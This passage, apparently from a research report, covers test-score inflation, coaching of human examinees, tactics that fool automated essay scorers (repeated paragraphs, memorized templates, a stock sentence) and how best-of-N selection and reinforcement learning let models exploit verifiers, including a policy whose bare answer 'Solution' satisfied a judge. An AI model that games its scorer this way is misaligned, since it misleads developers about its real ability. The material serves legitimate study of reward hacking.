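Scores on the Texas state test, the TAAS, rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the TAAS to graduate, and the results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. The state released the questions after each sitting, and the next year's test looked much the same. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared these gains with those on NAEP. From 1994 to 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations,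 depending on ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about as much as in the country as a whole. If the NAEP gains reflect the real improvement, only 30–40% of the TAAS gain was real. Differences in noise between the two tests could hardly explain a gap that large.

The exception was fourth-grade mathematics, where NAEP scores in Texas rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well ahead of the rest of the country. Gains on TAAS, the state's own test, were larger still, although Klein and colleagues had to measure them over a different period, from 1994 to 1998. Texas pupils had therefore improved, but by less than their TAAS scores implied.

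The gap in reading scores between black and white fourth-graders also changed differently on the two tests. On NAEP, it was one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than four years earlier. On the TAAS, it had shrunk to about half that size. A ceiling effect may explain part of the narrowing, since some pupils, more often white ones, were already answering nearly every question correctly and had no room to improve. But a ceiling would also hold down average gains on the TAAS, which makes the difference between the two tests' gains harder to explain.

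### Twenty schools where the correlation vanished

Klein and colleagues had become interested in Texas because of an odd result in 20 of its schools. In spring 1997, about 2,000 fifth-graders there took the TAAS in reading and mathematics. A few weeks later, the researchers gave them a multiple-choice science test, an open-ended mathematics test, and a practical science test in which pupils ran experiments and wrote up the results. The researchers then calculated correlations both across individual pupils and across school averages.

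| Correlation between | Across pupils | Across schools |
|---|---|---|
| The three other tests | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| TAAS and the other tests | 0.42 to 0.53 | −0.07 to 0.21 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Share of poor pupils and the other tests | −0.10 to −0.18 | −0.66 to −0.76 |
| Share of poor pupils and TAAS | −0.08 and −0.14 | 0.13 and −0.21 |

Here a poor pupil is one who gets free or reduced-price school lunches.

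Averaging scores by school usually strengthens the correlations between tests, because individual pupils' good and bad days cancel out. This happened among the three other tests. Pupils with high TAAS scores also tended to do well on those tests, but that correlation nearly disappeared in the school averages. Across schools, TAAS mathematics had a correlation of 0.85 with TAAS reading and 0.02 with the other mathematics test. TAAS mathematics also lacked the usual link with poverty, since the schools with the fewest poor pupils and those with the most both outscored the schools in the middle.

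One possible reason is that schools decide how to prepare for a test, so preparation varies mainly from school to school. In the earlier model, averaging a school's scores removes the noise but not the part of the irrelevant feature F that its pupils share. Teachers in low-performing Texas schools reported preparing pupils for the test more often than other teachers did. If F is high where quality is low, it can offset the low quality in the school's average. Pupils within a school get similar preparation, so the test still ranks them about as well as before.

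Such a failure would barely show in the correlations across individual pupils. Differences between schools made up only about 8% of the variance in TAAS mathematics scores, and about the same share on the other mathematics test. If the correlation between schools fell from 0.75 to zero, the correlation across pupils would drop by just 0.06. The TAAS correlations across pupils are about 0.07 lower, on average, than those among the other tests. Anyone who checked the TAAS only on individual pupils would have concluded that it was working. The checkpoints in the earlier invented run showed the same pattern.

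Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from these schools. All 20 came from one part of Texas and were not chosen to represent even that part. With so few schools, a correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.44 to 0.44, so similar schools could show a modest positive correlation, though one as strong as those among the other tests is much less likely. Range restriction is not a convincing explanation for the low correlation, since these schools differed enough for scores on the other tests to correlate with each other.

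### State tests since 2009

Researchers studied Texas because its gains were extraordinary, so score inflation there may have been worse than usual. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) gives a broader estimate by comparing two-year trends on NAEP and on state tests between 2009 and 2024. It leaves out periods in which a state changed its test or pass marks, and its main estimates exclude the pandemic years. On average, state trends exceeded NAEP trends by 0.05 standard deviations per two years. Earlier studies found a gap of 0.08, both for four states in the 1990s and for 26 states from 2003 to 2005.

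An excess of 0.05 standard deviations every two years is small compared with the early results from Kentucky. But if it built up for ten years on an unchanged test, it would reach 0.25 standard deviations, about the reading benefit that researchers found for small classes in Tennessee. It can also change the direction of a trend. In the May 2026 version of their paper, reardon and colleagues report that after 2015, state scores rose by an average of 0.041 standard deviations every two years, while NAEP scores in the same states and subjects fell by 0.008. The excess varied over time and was almost zero between 2011 and 2013.

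The two kinds of test agree to a considerable extent on which states improve faster, but estimates of how closely they agree depend on an assumption about linking error. To compare two years' tests, a state repeats some questions and uses them to put both tests on one scale. If pupils do unusually well on those few questions, the state's average shifts. This is linking error, and testing more pupils doesn't reduce it. States don't publish its size, so researchers have to estimate it.

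The estimate matters because of how the correlation works:

correlation of true trends = covariance / √(true variance of NAEP trends × true variance of state trends)

The total variance of the observed state trends is fixed, so the more of it researchers attribute to linking error, the less true variance remains. For the years after 2015, the May version gives a covariance of 0.00168. If linking error is zero, the true variances are 0.00101 for NAEP and 0.00746 for state tests, and the correlation is 0.61. If linking error has a variance of 0.004, at the top of the plausible range, the true variance of state trends drops to 0.00369 and the correlation rises to 0.87. In the August revision, reardon and colleagues estimated the linking error from how much more a state's trends differed between grades on state tests than on NAEP, and got a correlation between 0.74 and 0.83.

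The average excess stays at about 0.05 whatever the assumption, because random linking errors largely cancel out across states. State tests thus overstate progress on average but still carry information about relative progress, enough that combining them with NAEP gives a better estimate than NAEP alone. NAEP's two-year trends have a reliability of only 0.45, so more than half of their variance is error. A gap between the two tests in a single state over two years is therefore weak evidence of inflation.

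### Disputed causes

A gap between two tests may have causes other than inflation. The tests may cover different content, and pupils may really have improved at what their state teaches. Reardon, Ho and Min say that the average excess they found fits this explanation as well as it fits inflation. Tests diverge even without high stakes. Koretz notes that in the 1970s, Iowa pupils' scores fell nearly twice as fast on one test in eighth grade as the same pupils' scores did on another a year later. A critique in the Nonpartisan Education Review dismisses one later Texas comparison as "apples and oranges", because the standards common to the two tests accounted for only 61% of the questions.

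In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) tested this explanation with data on individual TAAS and NAEP questions. Differences in the skills and formats on the two tests accounted for the TAAS's larger gains among fourth-graders, but not for the trend among eighth-graders. Several obvious explanations, such as NAEP's open-ended questions and calculator use, did not account for the larger gains. Jacob also found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

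Differences in test content therefore explain part of the gap in Texas. They are a poor explanation for the gaps in Kentucky, where the law tied the state tests to NAEP's frameworks, and in the 1991 district, where Test C had been the official measure four years earlier. Even where content explains a gap, the scores may still mislead. If fourth-graders improved only on the skills and formats of the TAAS, their gain is good evidence about those skills but exaggerates their progress in mathematics.

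Low motivation is a weaker objection. Pupils have little reason to try hard on NAEP, which may lower their scores, but Klein and colleagues point out that it should lower them by about the same amount each year. Low motivation could explain why state scores pull further ahead of NAEP scores only if pupils' effort on NAEP kept falling. Results on the parallel form in the 1991 study also showed no sign that pupils tried less when a test didn't count.

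Some critics accept that scores were inflated but blame cheating and lax security instead of high stakes. In the 1980s John Cannell, a physician, showed that almost every state claimed to be above the national average, which became known as the Lake Wobegon effect. According to *Teaching to the test*, he mainly blamed dishonest educators and poor test security, and apart from one test in Texas, he didn't analyse the high-stakes tests that about twenty states had by then developed. Richard Phelps argues in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that if high stakes caused the inflation, it should be worse where stakes are higher and in grades closer to a high-stakes exam, and coaching alone should raise scores. If stakes were the only cause, inflation should be unrelated to lax security and cheating.

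That last condition goes further than Koretz's account, which includes cheating among the responses to pressure. Stakes give people a reason to raise scores dishonestly, and lax security gives them the chance, so evidence for one doesn't count against the other. Cheating may well have contributed in Texas, where teachers gave the TAAS to their own pupils and some cases were documented. It fits the 1991 results less easily, because pupils should have done clearly worse on the parallel form if teachers had leaked the official questions or altered answer sheets. Altered answer sheets also wouldn't explain why scores rise most on the content that earlier tests had emphasized. Tighter security would stop cheating, but it wouldn't prevent reallocation or coaching.

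The last objection came from within RAND, the research institute that published Klein and colleagues' paper. In the same year, David Grissmer and colleagues adjusted NAEP scores for pupils' backgrounds and found that Texas scored higher than most other states. Some readers credited the state's accountability system for this. Klein and colleagues observe that Grissmer's team compared states with one another on NAEP, whereas their own paper compared gains on NAEP with gains on the TAAS. Texas may have had both better schools than its demographics would suggest and inflated scores on its state test. But its pupils made about the same progress as pupils nationally. Between fourth grade in 1992 and eighth grade in 1996, white pupils gained 56 points on the NAEP mathematics scale in Texas and 54 nationally, and black pupils gained 50 points both in Texas and nationally.

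## Coaching and gaming by human test-takers

Individual applicants also prepare for tests. Researchers have mostly studied the effects by checking whether scores still predict later grades after applicants prepare, whereas the research in schools compared gains on two tests. Psychometricians call an outcome such as later grades the criterion, and they call its correlation with test scores predictive validity. "Coaching" here means any preparation for a particular test, from a few sample questions to months of lessons. Most studies of applicants found that coaching raised scores without making them worse predictors.

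### How much coaching raises scores

Reviews cited in *The Effect of Coaching on the Predictive Validity of Scholastic Aptitude Tests* (Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar, 1998) found that several weeks of coaching for the SAT, an American university admissions test, raise scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. This is in addition to the seventh of a standard deviation that people gain just by retaking the test.

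In *SAT Coaching, Bias and Causal Inference*, Briggs (2002) notes that coaching companies charged roughly $800 for 30–40 hours of lessons and claimed average gains of 100–140 points over two sections, each scored from 200 to 800. Using a national survey of the 1991–92 class of high school seniors, he estimated the effect at 3–20 points on the verbal section and 10–28 in mathematics. Pupils who pay for a course differ from those who don't, so such estimates depend on how a researcher adjusts for the differences. Small changes to the setup of one of Briggs's two statistical models produced quite different estimates.

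Messick and Jungeblut (1980), in *Time and Method in Coaching for the SAT*, found that coaching has diminishing returns, with each further equal gain in scores requiring a multiple of the teaching time. They estimated that the first 20 hours add 0.2 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.125 in verbal scores, but that doubling those gains takes a total of 120 hours in mathematics and 250 in verbal. On a logarithmic curve through these figures, each doubling of the hours beyond the first 20 adds about 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.03 in verbal. To gain much more than 20–30 points on a section, a student would need almost as much time as full-time schooling. The longer programmes may also have taught more content, in which case some of the later gains came from learning rather than test practice.

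### Three outcomes of coaching

In 1981 Messick distinguished three ways in which coaching can raise a score. *Effects of Organizationally Endorsed Coaching on Performance and Validity of Situational Judgment Tests* (Stemig, Sackett and Lievens, 2015) restates them along with the effect each should have on validity. The Carnegie Foundation's *Coaching and Test Validity* (2007) illustrates the same three outcomes with an applicant who would have narrowly missed admission without coaching.

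| What coaching changes | What happens to the borderline applicant | Expected effect on predictive validity |
|---|---|---|
| The score but not the ability | Gets in and does badly | Falls |
| An obstacle that held the score down, such as anxiety or an unfamiliar format | Gets in and does well, as they would have without coaching | Rises |
| The ability itself | Gets in and does well because of what they learned | Stays the same |

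The first row assumes that some people gain more from tricks than others, since an equal gain for everyone would leave the correlation unchanged.

Coaching is most likely to raise validity when it is short and people have never seen the type of test before. Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar describe two such studies. In 1960, Ortar gave 397 children aged 6–14 an unfamiliar test in three parts and used the middle part to coach them. Their scores on the last part agreed better with their teachers' assessments than their scores on the first part did. In 1976, Bashi gave 4,559 Israeli Arab pupils a test of abstract patterns twice, with about an hour of coaching in between. Scores rose by half to three-quarters of a standard deviation and became slightly better predictors of school achievement. An hour can hardly have improved the pupils' reasoning ability that much, so most of the gain probably came from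 understanding what they were supposed to do.

Practice can also help adults. In 1985, Powers studied 5,107 undergraduates who had tested themselves to varying degrees on sample material for a section of the GRE, the American graduate admissions test. He concluded that such preparation "may enhance rather than impair test validity".

Marron's 1965 study of long preparatory programmes had a less favourable result. Students gained about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the SAT and related tests. In the programmes with the largest gains, scores then overpredicted students' performance at military academies and selective colleges, as one would expect if part of the gain came from test-specific skills. Bashi's pupils gained about as much, so the size of a gain doesn't show which of Messick's outcomes produced it.

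### A randomized trial in Israel

Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar thought the earlier studies had too little control over who received coaching and how much, so they ran a randomized trial. They recruited 366 students at eight Israeli institutes where people complete their school-leaving exams before applying to university. All the students had already taken the Psychometric Entrance Test (PET), which Israeli universities use in admissions alongside those exams. The researchers randomly assigned students to coaching or no coaching in a 3:1 ratio, giving 271 coached and 95 uncoached students. Both groups took PET and then a parallel form about six weeks later. Between the two tests, the coached group took a course of about 40 hours, including homework.

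The course had 24 units. Two covered general test-taking technique, and the others each analysed one type of question. For verbal analogies, for example, instructors sorted the possible relations between two words into about ten kinds, had the students practise them, and finished with a timed test. The institute that makes PET supported the study and supplied most of the practice questions.

Coached students gained 24.5 points on the combined verbal and quantitative score, while uncoached students gained 0.7. The score has a standard deviation of 100 in the wider population, so the effect of coaching was about a quarter of a standard deviation, similar to its effect on the SAT. The researchers used the students' average on their school-leaving exams, which consist mainly of open-ended questions, as the criterion. The table gives the correlation between this average and PET scores.

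| PET section | Coached, before | Coached, after | Uncoached, first test | Uncoached, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.328 | 0.404 | 0.463 | 0.557 |
| Quantitative | 0.389 | 0.421 | 0.475 | 0.529 |
| Verbal and quantitative combined | 0.409 | 0.469 | 0.548 | 0.600 |
| English (no coaching) | 0.444 | 0.471 | 0.388 | 0.350 |

The combined score predicted exam results slightly better the second time in both groups, but neither change was statistically significant. The improvements were nearly equal, so coaching was probably not the cause. The researchers tested whether a single formula for predicting exam results from PET scores would favour coached applicants over uncoached ones, and found no significant prediction bias.

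The trial had several weaknesses. The researchers could obtain exam results for only 274 students, so they lost about a quarter of the sample. The remaining groups were not well matched, since the coached students' initial scores were 23 points higher and less predictive. The researchers then picked 136 coached students who resembled the uncoached group. For them the correlation rose from 0.549 to 0.586, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain the result. Some students had also sat some of the exams before they entered the institute, so the criterion was partly concurrent.

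### Why the correlation barely moves

A more basic problem is that coaching of this size could hardly have damaged the correlation, even if it had taught nothing but tricks. Suppose that tricks add d standard deviations to the scores of a share p of the examinees, regardless of ability. Then

new correlation = old correlation / √(1 + p(1 − p)d²)

If half the examinees gain 0.25 standard deviations from tricks, the correlation falls by less than 1%. The tricks would have to raise their scores by almost a full standard deviation to lower it by 10%.

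Baydar (1990), in *Effects of Coaching on the Validity of the SAT*, reached a similar conclusion using a simulation based on student data from four colleges. The simulation included only gains from test-specific tricks and assumed that the share of coached students grew by one percentage point a year. Baydar concluded that the growth of coaching had probably lowered the SAT's validity by no more than 1% in ten years. The SAT's actual validity fell by 8% between 1976 and 1985, so most of that decline must have had other causes.

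In the Israeli trial, everyone in the coached group was assigned to the same course, so the correlation within that group could fall only if some students benefited more than others. Gains varied more in the coached group than in the uncoached one, which implies that the benefit of coaching had a standard deviation of about 15 points. Even if differences in benefit were unrelated to ability, the correlation would have dropped only from 0.409 to about 0.400. The researchers calculated that they had only a 57% chance of detecting a change of 0.10 in the coached group.

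The check for prediction bias is more informative. If coaching inflates scores, coached students should do worse in their exams than uncoached students with the same PET score. The published averages show such a gap, about 1.4 points on exams with a standard deviation of about 9. If none of the PET gain had carried over to the exams, the gap would have been about 1.5 points. But the margin of error is more than two points either way, so the data are consistent with the gain being wholly real or wholly spurious. The gap could also have appeared even if the gain was real, because the researchers offered the uncoached students the course after their second test, and some may have caught up before their remaining exams.

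The trial is therefore good evidence that coaching doesn't badly disrupt the ranking of applicants, which is what a university needs the test for, but weak evidence on whether the coached students improved at anything except PET.

Stemig and colleagues' study has the same limitation. It surveyed 1,085 people taking the Belgian medical school entrance exam for the first time and compared their scores on a situational judgment test, in which applicants choose the best response to a described situation. Those who had attended a university's information session scored 0.51 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, and those who had done the exercises in the official brochure scored 0.39 higher. Adjusting for school performance and parents' education reduced these differences only a little. Applicants who had paid for a private tutor scored 0.19 lower than the rest.

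Most kinds of coaching had no significant relation to students' later grades in courses on interpersonal skills, so the higher scores may not have reflected better skills. The exception was reading the brochure, and Stemig and colleagues suspect that conscientious people were more likely to read it. The test's correlation with those grades was 0.169, or 0.153 after they controlled for coaching, and they concluded that coaching had not materially reduced validity. But grades were available for only 154 students, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.169 correlation is wide, from about 0.01 to 0.32.

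### Writing for an automated scorer

Learned verifiers score some test-takers' essays. One is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the maker of the GRE, developed to predict the score that a trained human reader would give an essay. It measures features such as grammar, organization and vocabulary, and weights them to fit human scores on past essays. In the version that ETS researchers studied in 2010, only two features concerned content, and both compared an essay's vocabulary with that of high- and low-scoring essays on the same topic.

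E-rater did well on ordinary essays. In *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues collected essays from about 1,700 prospective graduate students. The program's score was within one point of a human reader's, on a six-point scale, for 93% of the essays. Two human readers were within one point of each other for 99%.

The same researchers then invited people to fool e-rater (*Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001). The 27 writers included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for, and wrote 63 essays intended to score either higher or lower than they deserved. E-rater's score was within one point of a human reader's on only about 65% of these essays, while the two human readers were within one point of each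 other on 92%. The correlation between the two readers' scores was 0.82, but between e-rater's scores and each reader's it was only about 0.4.

Writers found it much easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low. Of the 30 essays meant to be overrated, 26 were, eight of them by two points or more. Of the 24 meant to be underrated, only ten were. The biggest discrepancies came from repeating paragraphs, but rambling or illogical essays also scored too high if they contained relevant words and complex sentences. The writers saw no scores as they worked. ETS later added filters that send repetitive essays straight to human readers.

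Researchers call such tactics construct-irrelevant response strategies, a term in the title of a 2014 paper by Bejar, Flor and colleagues, *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*. Some of these tactics may have affected scores on real exams. When ETS researchers compared e-rater with human readers on more than 750,000 GRE essays from 2006 and 2007, the average scores were almost identical overall, but for test-takers in China, e-rater's scores on one type of essay were up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than the readers' scores. *A Few More E-Rater Notes*, from TOEFL Resources, quotes ETS researchers who suggest that one reason may be coaching schools that have students memorize long passages. A human reader may notice that a memorized passage doesn't quite fit the question, while e-rater gives credit for its grammar and structure.

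The researchers recommended using e-rater only to check the human score. If the two scores differ by no more than half a point, the human score is final. Otherwise a second person reads the essay, and the two human scores are averaged. A memorized passage that raises only the e-rater score therefore doesn't raise the final score. However, over 40% of essays would still need a second reader.

Pearson, which runs a rival English test, tried to detect memorized text directly. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes test-takers who memorize an essay with gaps and fill them with words from the question. Pearson's detector looks for overlap with known templates. In a sample of 106 essays, it caught 32 of the 55 that human experts had marked as heavily templated and flagged none of the others.

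The detection rate declined steadily after Pearson put the first version of the detector into use. The researchers found from recent essays and social media that test-takers had switched to new templates after hearing that "the algorithm" had changed. Detections jumped with each new version, then declined again. But more online videos also began telling viewers that a template alone would not earn a high score and that they had to address the question in correct English. Blocking the easiest exploits thus seems to have pushed some people towards the skill the test is meant to measure.

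### Testing a scorer before people exploit it

Test makers can look for an automated scorer's weaknesses in advance. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, set out to quantify how susceptible these programs are to gaming. A patent by Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, describes the basic procedure. The tester has the program score a set of responses, alters each one as a dishonest test-taker might, and has the program score them again. The change in scores shows how much the program rewards that tactic.

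In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) ran this kind of test on a scorer that their company, Acuity Insights, built with language models. The scorer rates short written answers about workplace and study situations for skills such as teamwork, and its designers intended it to ignore writing quality. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real answers and compared the new scores with the old.

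| Change to the answer | Change in score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Repeat the whole answer | −0.24 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | −0.01 |
| Add a summary of the situation | 0.01 |
| Add a stock sentence promising a respectful approach | 0.16 |

Repetition lowered scores here, although in an earlier study of a different scorer it had raised them by almost a full point on a six-point scale. Random typing errors made little difference until they affected about a third of the characters. The scorer gave very low marks to answers written for a different question. On these tests, it was much harder to fool than early versions of e-rater.

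The twelve-word stock sentence that Walsh and Ivan tested raised scores by nearly as much as a few weeks of SAT coaching. The spread of scores also narrowed, which suggests that weak answers gained the most. Walsh and Ivan tested one such sentence and say that combinations need more study. Such a test measures only the tactics its designers thought of, and someone who could try thousands of sentences might well find a better one.

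A scorer can also become less accurate without anyone trying to fool it. When ETS researchers had language models write GRE essays, e-rater scored them higher than human readers did. The readers judged the content more harshly, and *AI-generated Essays* (2024) describes the writing as nearly faultless in language but shallow in meaning. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, explains that among human writers, good grammar and clear organization often go with good reasoning, so e-rater could use them as indirect evidence of it. That evidence is much weaker for language models, which write fluently whether or not the argument is any good. Hao doesn't regard this as a flaw in e-rater, because ETS built it for essays by people. But anyone who trained a language model with such a scorer would be using it on the kind of text it scores least accurately.

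### From examinees to trained models

Some of these findings apply fairly directly to models in training. A policy may score higher early on by learning to put its answers where the checker extracts them, much as Bashi's pupils gained from an hour's introduction to an unfamiliar test. Its score then measures its mathematical ability more accurately, though that ability hasn't improved. Developers can also expect Pearson's problem, in which blocking one exploit leads to another.

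The biggest difference between human test-takers and models in training is the number of attempts. Suppose one response in 10,000 happens to contain a trick that fools the scorer. An applicant who takes a test twice has a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting on it. A training run of 76,800 responses, the size Lyu and colleagues used, would produce it about eight times even if training did not change how often it appeared.

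People also put limited effort into preparation. In a 2005 study, Powers sent GRE applicants 27, 54 or 108 of the possible essay questions in advance. The 199 who reported back had used six or seven of them to prepare, on average, regardless of how many they had received. Those whose test included a question they had prepared for scored no better than the rest.

Test-takers also risk more than models do by giving odd responses. An applicant who submitted a one-word essay would probably lose a university place, so human exploits tend to look like real essays. When a policy's response fails, the policy only becomes slightly less likely to repeat it. It can therefore arrive at answers that no sensible examinee would risk, such as the single word "Solution", which satisfied the judge in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Exploits that strange are at least easy for a person to recognize, whereas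 Pearson's raters often gave a template the benefit of the doubt until they had seen it several times.

Human test-takers get slower and less specific feedback than models in training. They typically receive a score for the whole exam and have to guess which sentences helped. Under GRPO, a phrase that appears only in accepted responses immediately becomes more probable. Test-takers pool what they learn through forums and coaching schools, but Pearson still saw them adapt over months.

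All of a policy's outputs also come from the same model, so a trick it learns on one problem can spread to its answers on all the others. Coaching lowers the correlation at least a little, because it reaches only some applicants and helps them unequally. A trick that a policy uses everywhere doesn't lower it at all, so the studies of coached applicants offer little reassurance about a trained model's gains.

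Training runs are much easier to study than human test-takers. Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar lost a quarter of the students in their study, and Briggs had to estimate what coached pupils would have scored without their courses. A developer can keep every output and give the same problems to a copy of the model saved before training. If a suspicious phrase keeps appearing, the developer can delete it from thousands of responses and rescore them with the verifier.

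## How selection for high scores finds a verifier's mistakes

A verifier that is right about almost every output can still pick a bad one from thousands. How often this happens depends on how large and how common its errors are, and on whether they move bad outputs to the top of the ranking. This is easiest to work out for best-of-N, because it doesn't change the policy.

### A verifier that is merely noisy

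Suppose that quality and score are jointly normal across a policy's outputs, with a correlation of 0.8, and that both are in standard deviations from their averages. The highest of 16 independent scores is then 1.77 on average, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.24. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove that the quality of the winning output is, on average, the correlation times its score. They split quality into two parts:

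Q = ρV + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

Here ρ is the correlation, V is the score and Z is noise unrelated to the score. Choosing by score doesn't affect Z, so Z still averages zero in the winner. Expected quality is therefore 0.8 × 1.77 = 1.4 at N = 16 and 0.8 × 3.24 = 2.6 at N = 1,000.

Quality keeps rising in this case, but only by 80% as much as the score. The developer can make up the difference with more samples. Selecting from 16 outputs with a perfect verifier raises quality by 1.77, and matching that with the noisy one takes about 45. Reddy M and Karmakar also derive a simpler formula for very large N, N^(1/ρ²), which gives 76 outputs here. In their simulations with a correlation of 0.5, the formula overstated the number of samples needed by up to 24 times.

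The correlation between score and quality looks much weaker among the highest-scoring outputs. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that as the score threshold for keeping outputs rises, the correlation among those kept falls towards zero, even as their average quality rises without limit. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. Range restriction again causes the fall in correlation.

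### One exploit in a thousand

Suppose one output in 1,000 is an exploit, with quality three standard deviations below average but a higher score than any ordinary output. Best-of-N picks an exploit whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

| N | Chance of picking an exploit | Expected quality without exploits | Expected quality with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
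| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 60 | 5.8% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.6 | −0.9 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 2.9 | −3.0 |

Quality peaks at around N = 60. By N = 600 the chosen output is no better, on average, than one picked at random, and at N = 5,000 it is almost always worthless. Yet the verifier ranks 99.9% of the policy's outputs as well as before. A developer who tested the verifier on 500 random outputs would have a 61% chance of seeing no exploit.

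The collapse is so complete because the exploit scores higher than every other answer. With a pass-or-fail verifier, an exploit can only tie with a correct answer. If half the policy's answers are correct and ties are broken at random, best-of-N returns an exploit about 0.2% of the time, however large N gets. On a problem so hard that only one answer in 1,000 is correct, exploits are as common as correct answers, and the chance of returning an exploit approaches a half as N grows.

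### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimization breaks the link between a measure and a goal. The noisy verifier is an example of the regressional form. A high score is due partly to quality and partly to lucky error, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no imperfect measure can avoid this, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it is apparently the easiest form to beat, using Bayes's rule. Both are right in a sense, because multiplying every score by 0.8 gives an accurate forecast of quality but leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-N still picks the same output.

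The rare exploit is an example of the extremal form, in which selection reaches a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal form often appears with little or no warning.

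The causal form arises when someone acts on a correlation without affecting its cause. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a learned verifier may come to reward length, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term only for interventions. Best-of-N only chooses among answers the policy already gives, and the length of those answers may still indicate how informative they are. Training changes how the policy writes, so it can make answers longer without making them more informative.

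In the adversarial form, another agent with its own goals manipulates the measure, as Pearson's test-takers did when they switched to new essay templates. Random sampling produced the exploit in the example above and selection kept it, so it is not adversarial. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies and warned that their results might not hold for models that can.

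### Overoptimization curves

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 6-billion-parameter verifier to predict whether a solution to a GSM8K problem was correct, then used it to choose among many solutions. Accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to about 400, then declined. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that larger searches risked finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Taking a majority vote among the top-ranked solutions helped, and with 3,200 solutions per problem, voting among about the top 30 worked best. A wrong solution with the highest score would be chosen on score alone, but it loses the vote unless other top-ranked solutions reach the same answer.

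To compare best-of-N with training, researchers use KL divergence. Rank all the outputs a policy might produce by score, and let u be an output's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Before selection every position is equally likely. After best-of-N the density at u is N × u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 outputs must all rank lower. The average logarithm of that density is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

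with natural logarithms. This gives 1.8 at N = 16, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000. In the noisy example, quality rises almost in proportion to the square root of KL, by 1.03 per unit at N = 2 and 1.07 at N = 1,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound on the true divergence. It is accurate when the sample is unlikely to contain the same output twice. If a policy has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as the sample gets larger. For short answers, the formula can therefore greatly overstate how far selection has moved the policy.

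Gao and colleagues measured quality against KL in a setting where they could score every output. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, a learned verifier of human preferences, as the standard of true quality. Its preferences served as training data for smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the small models and tracked the large model's score. Writing d for the square root of KL and R for the gain in true quality, they fitted these curves:

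best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how strongly further optimization erodes them. The peak is where the slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-N and α − β log d − β for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain in quality at the peak | α² / 4β | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
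| d at which the whole gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |

Best-of-N thus loses all its gain when KL reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and the curve then predicted results up to N = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a lower β under both methods, which the researchers interpreted as greater robustness to extremal failures. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size. If α stays fixed, halving β doubles both the value of d at which best-of-N peaks and the quality gained there. In reinforcement learning, it multiplies the value of d at the peak by e^(α/β), where β is the value before halving. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policies of 1.2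 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model any faster.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same quality, so a KL that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. Plotting true quality against the training score made the two methods look much more alike. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on true quality as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend on their training settings.

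### What later work confirmed and revised

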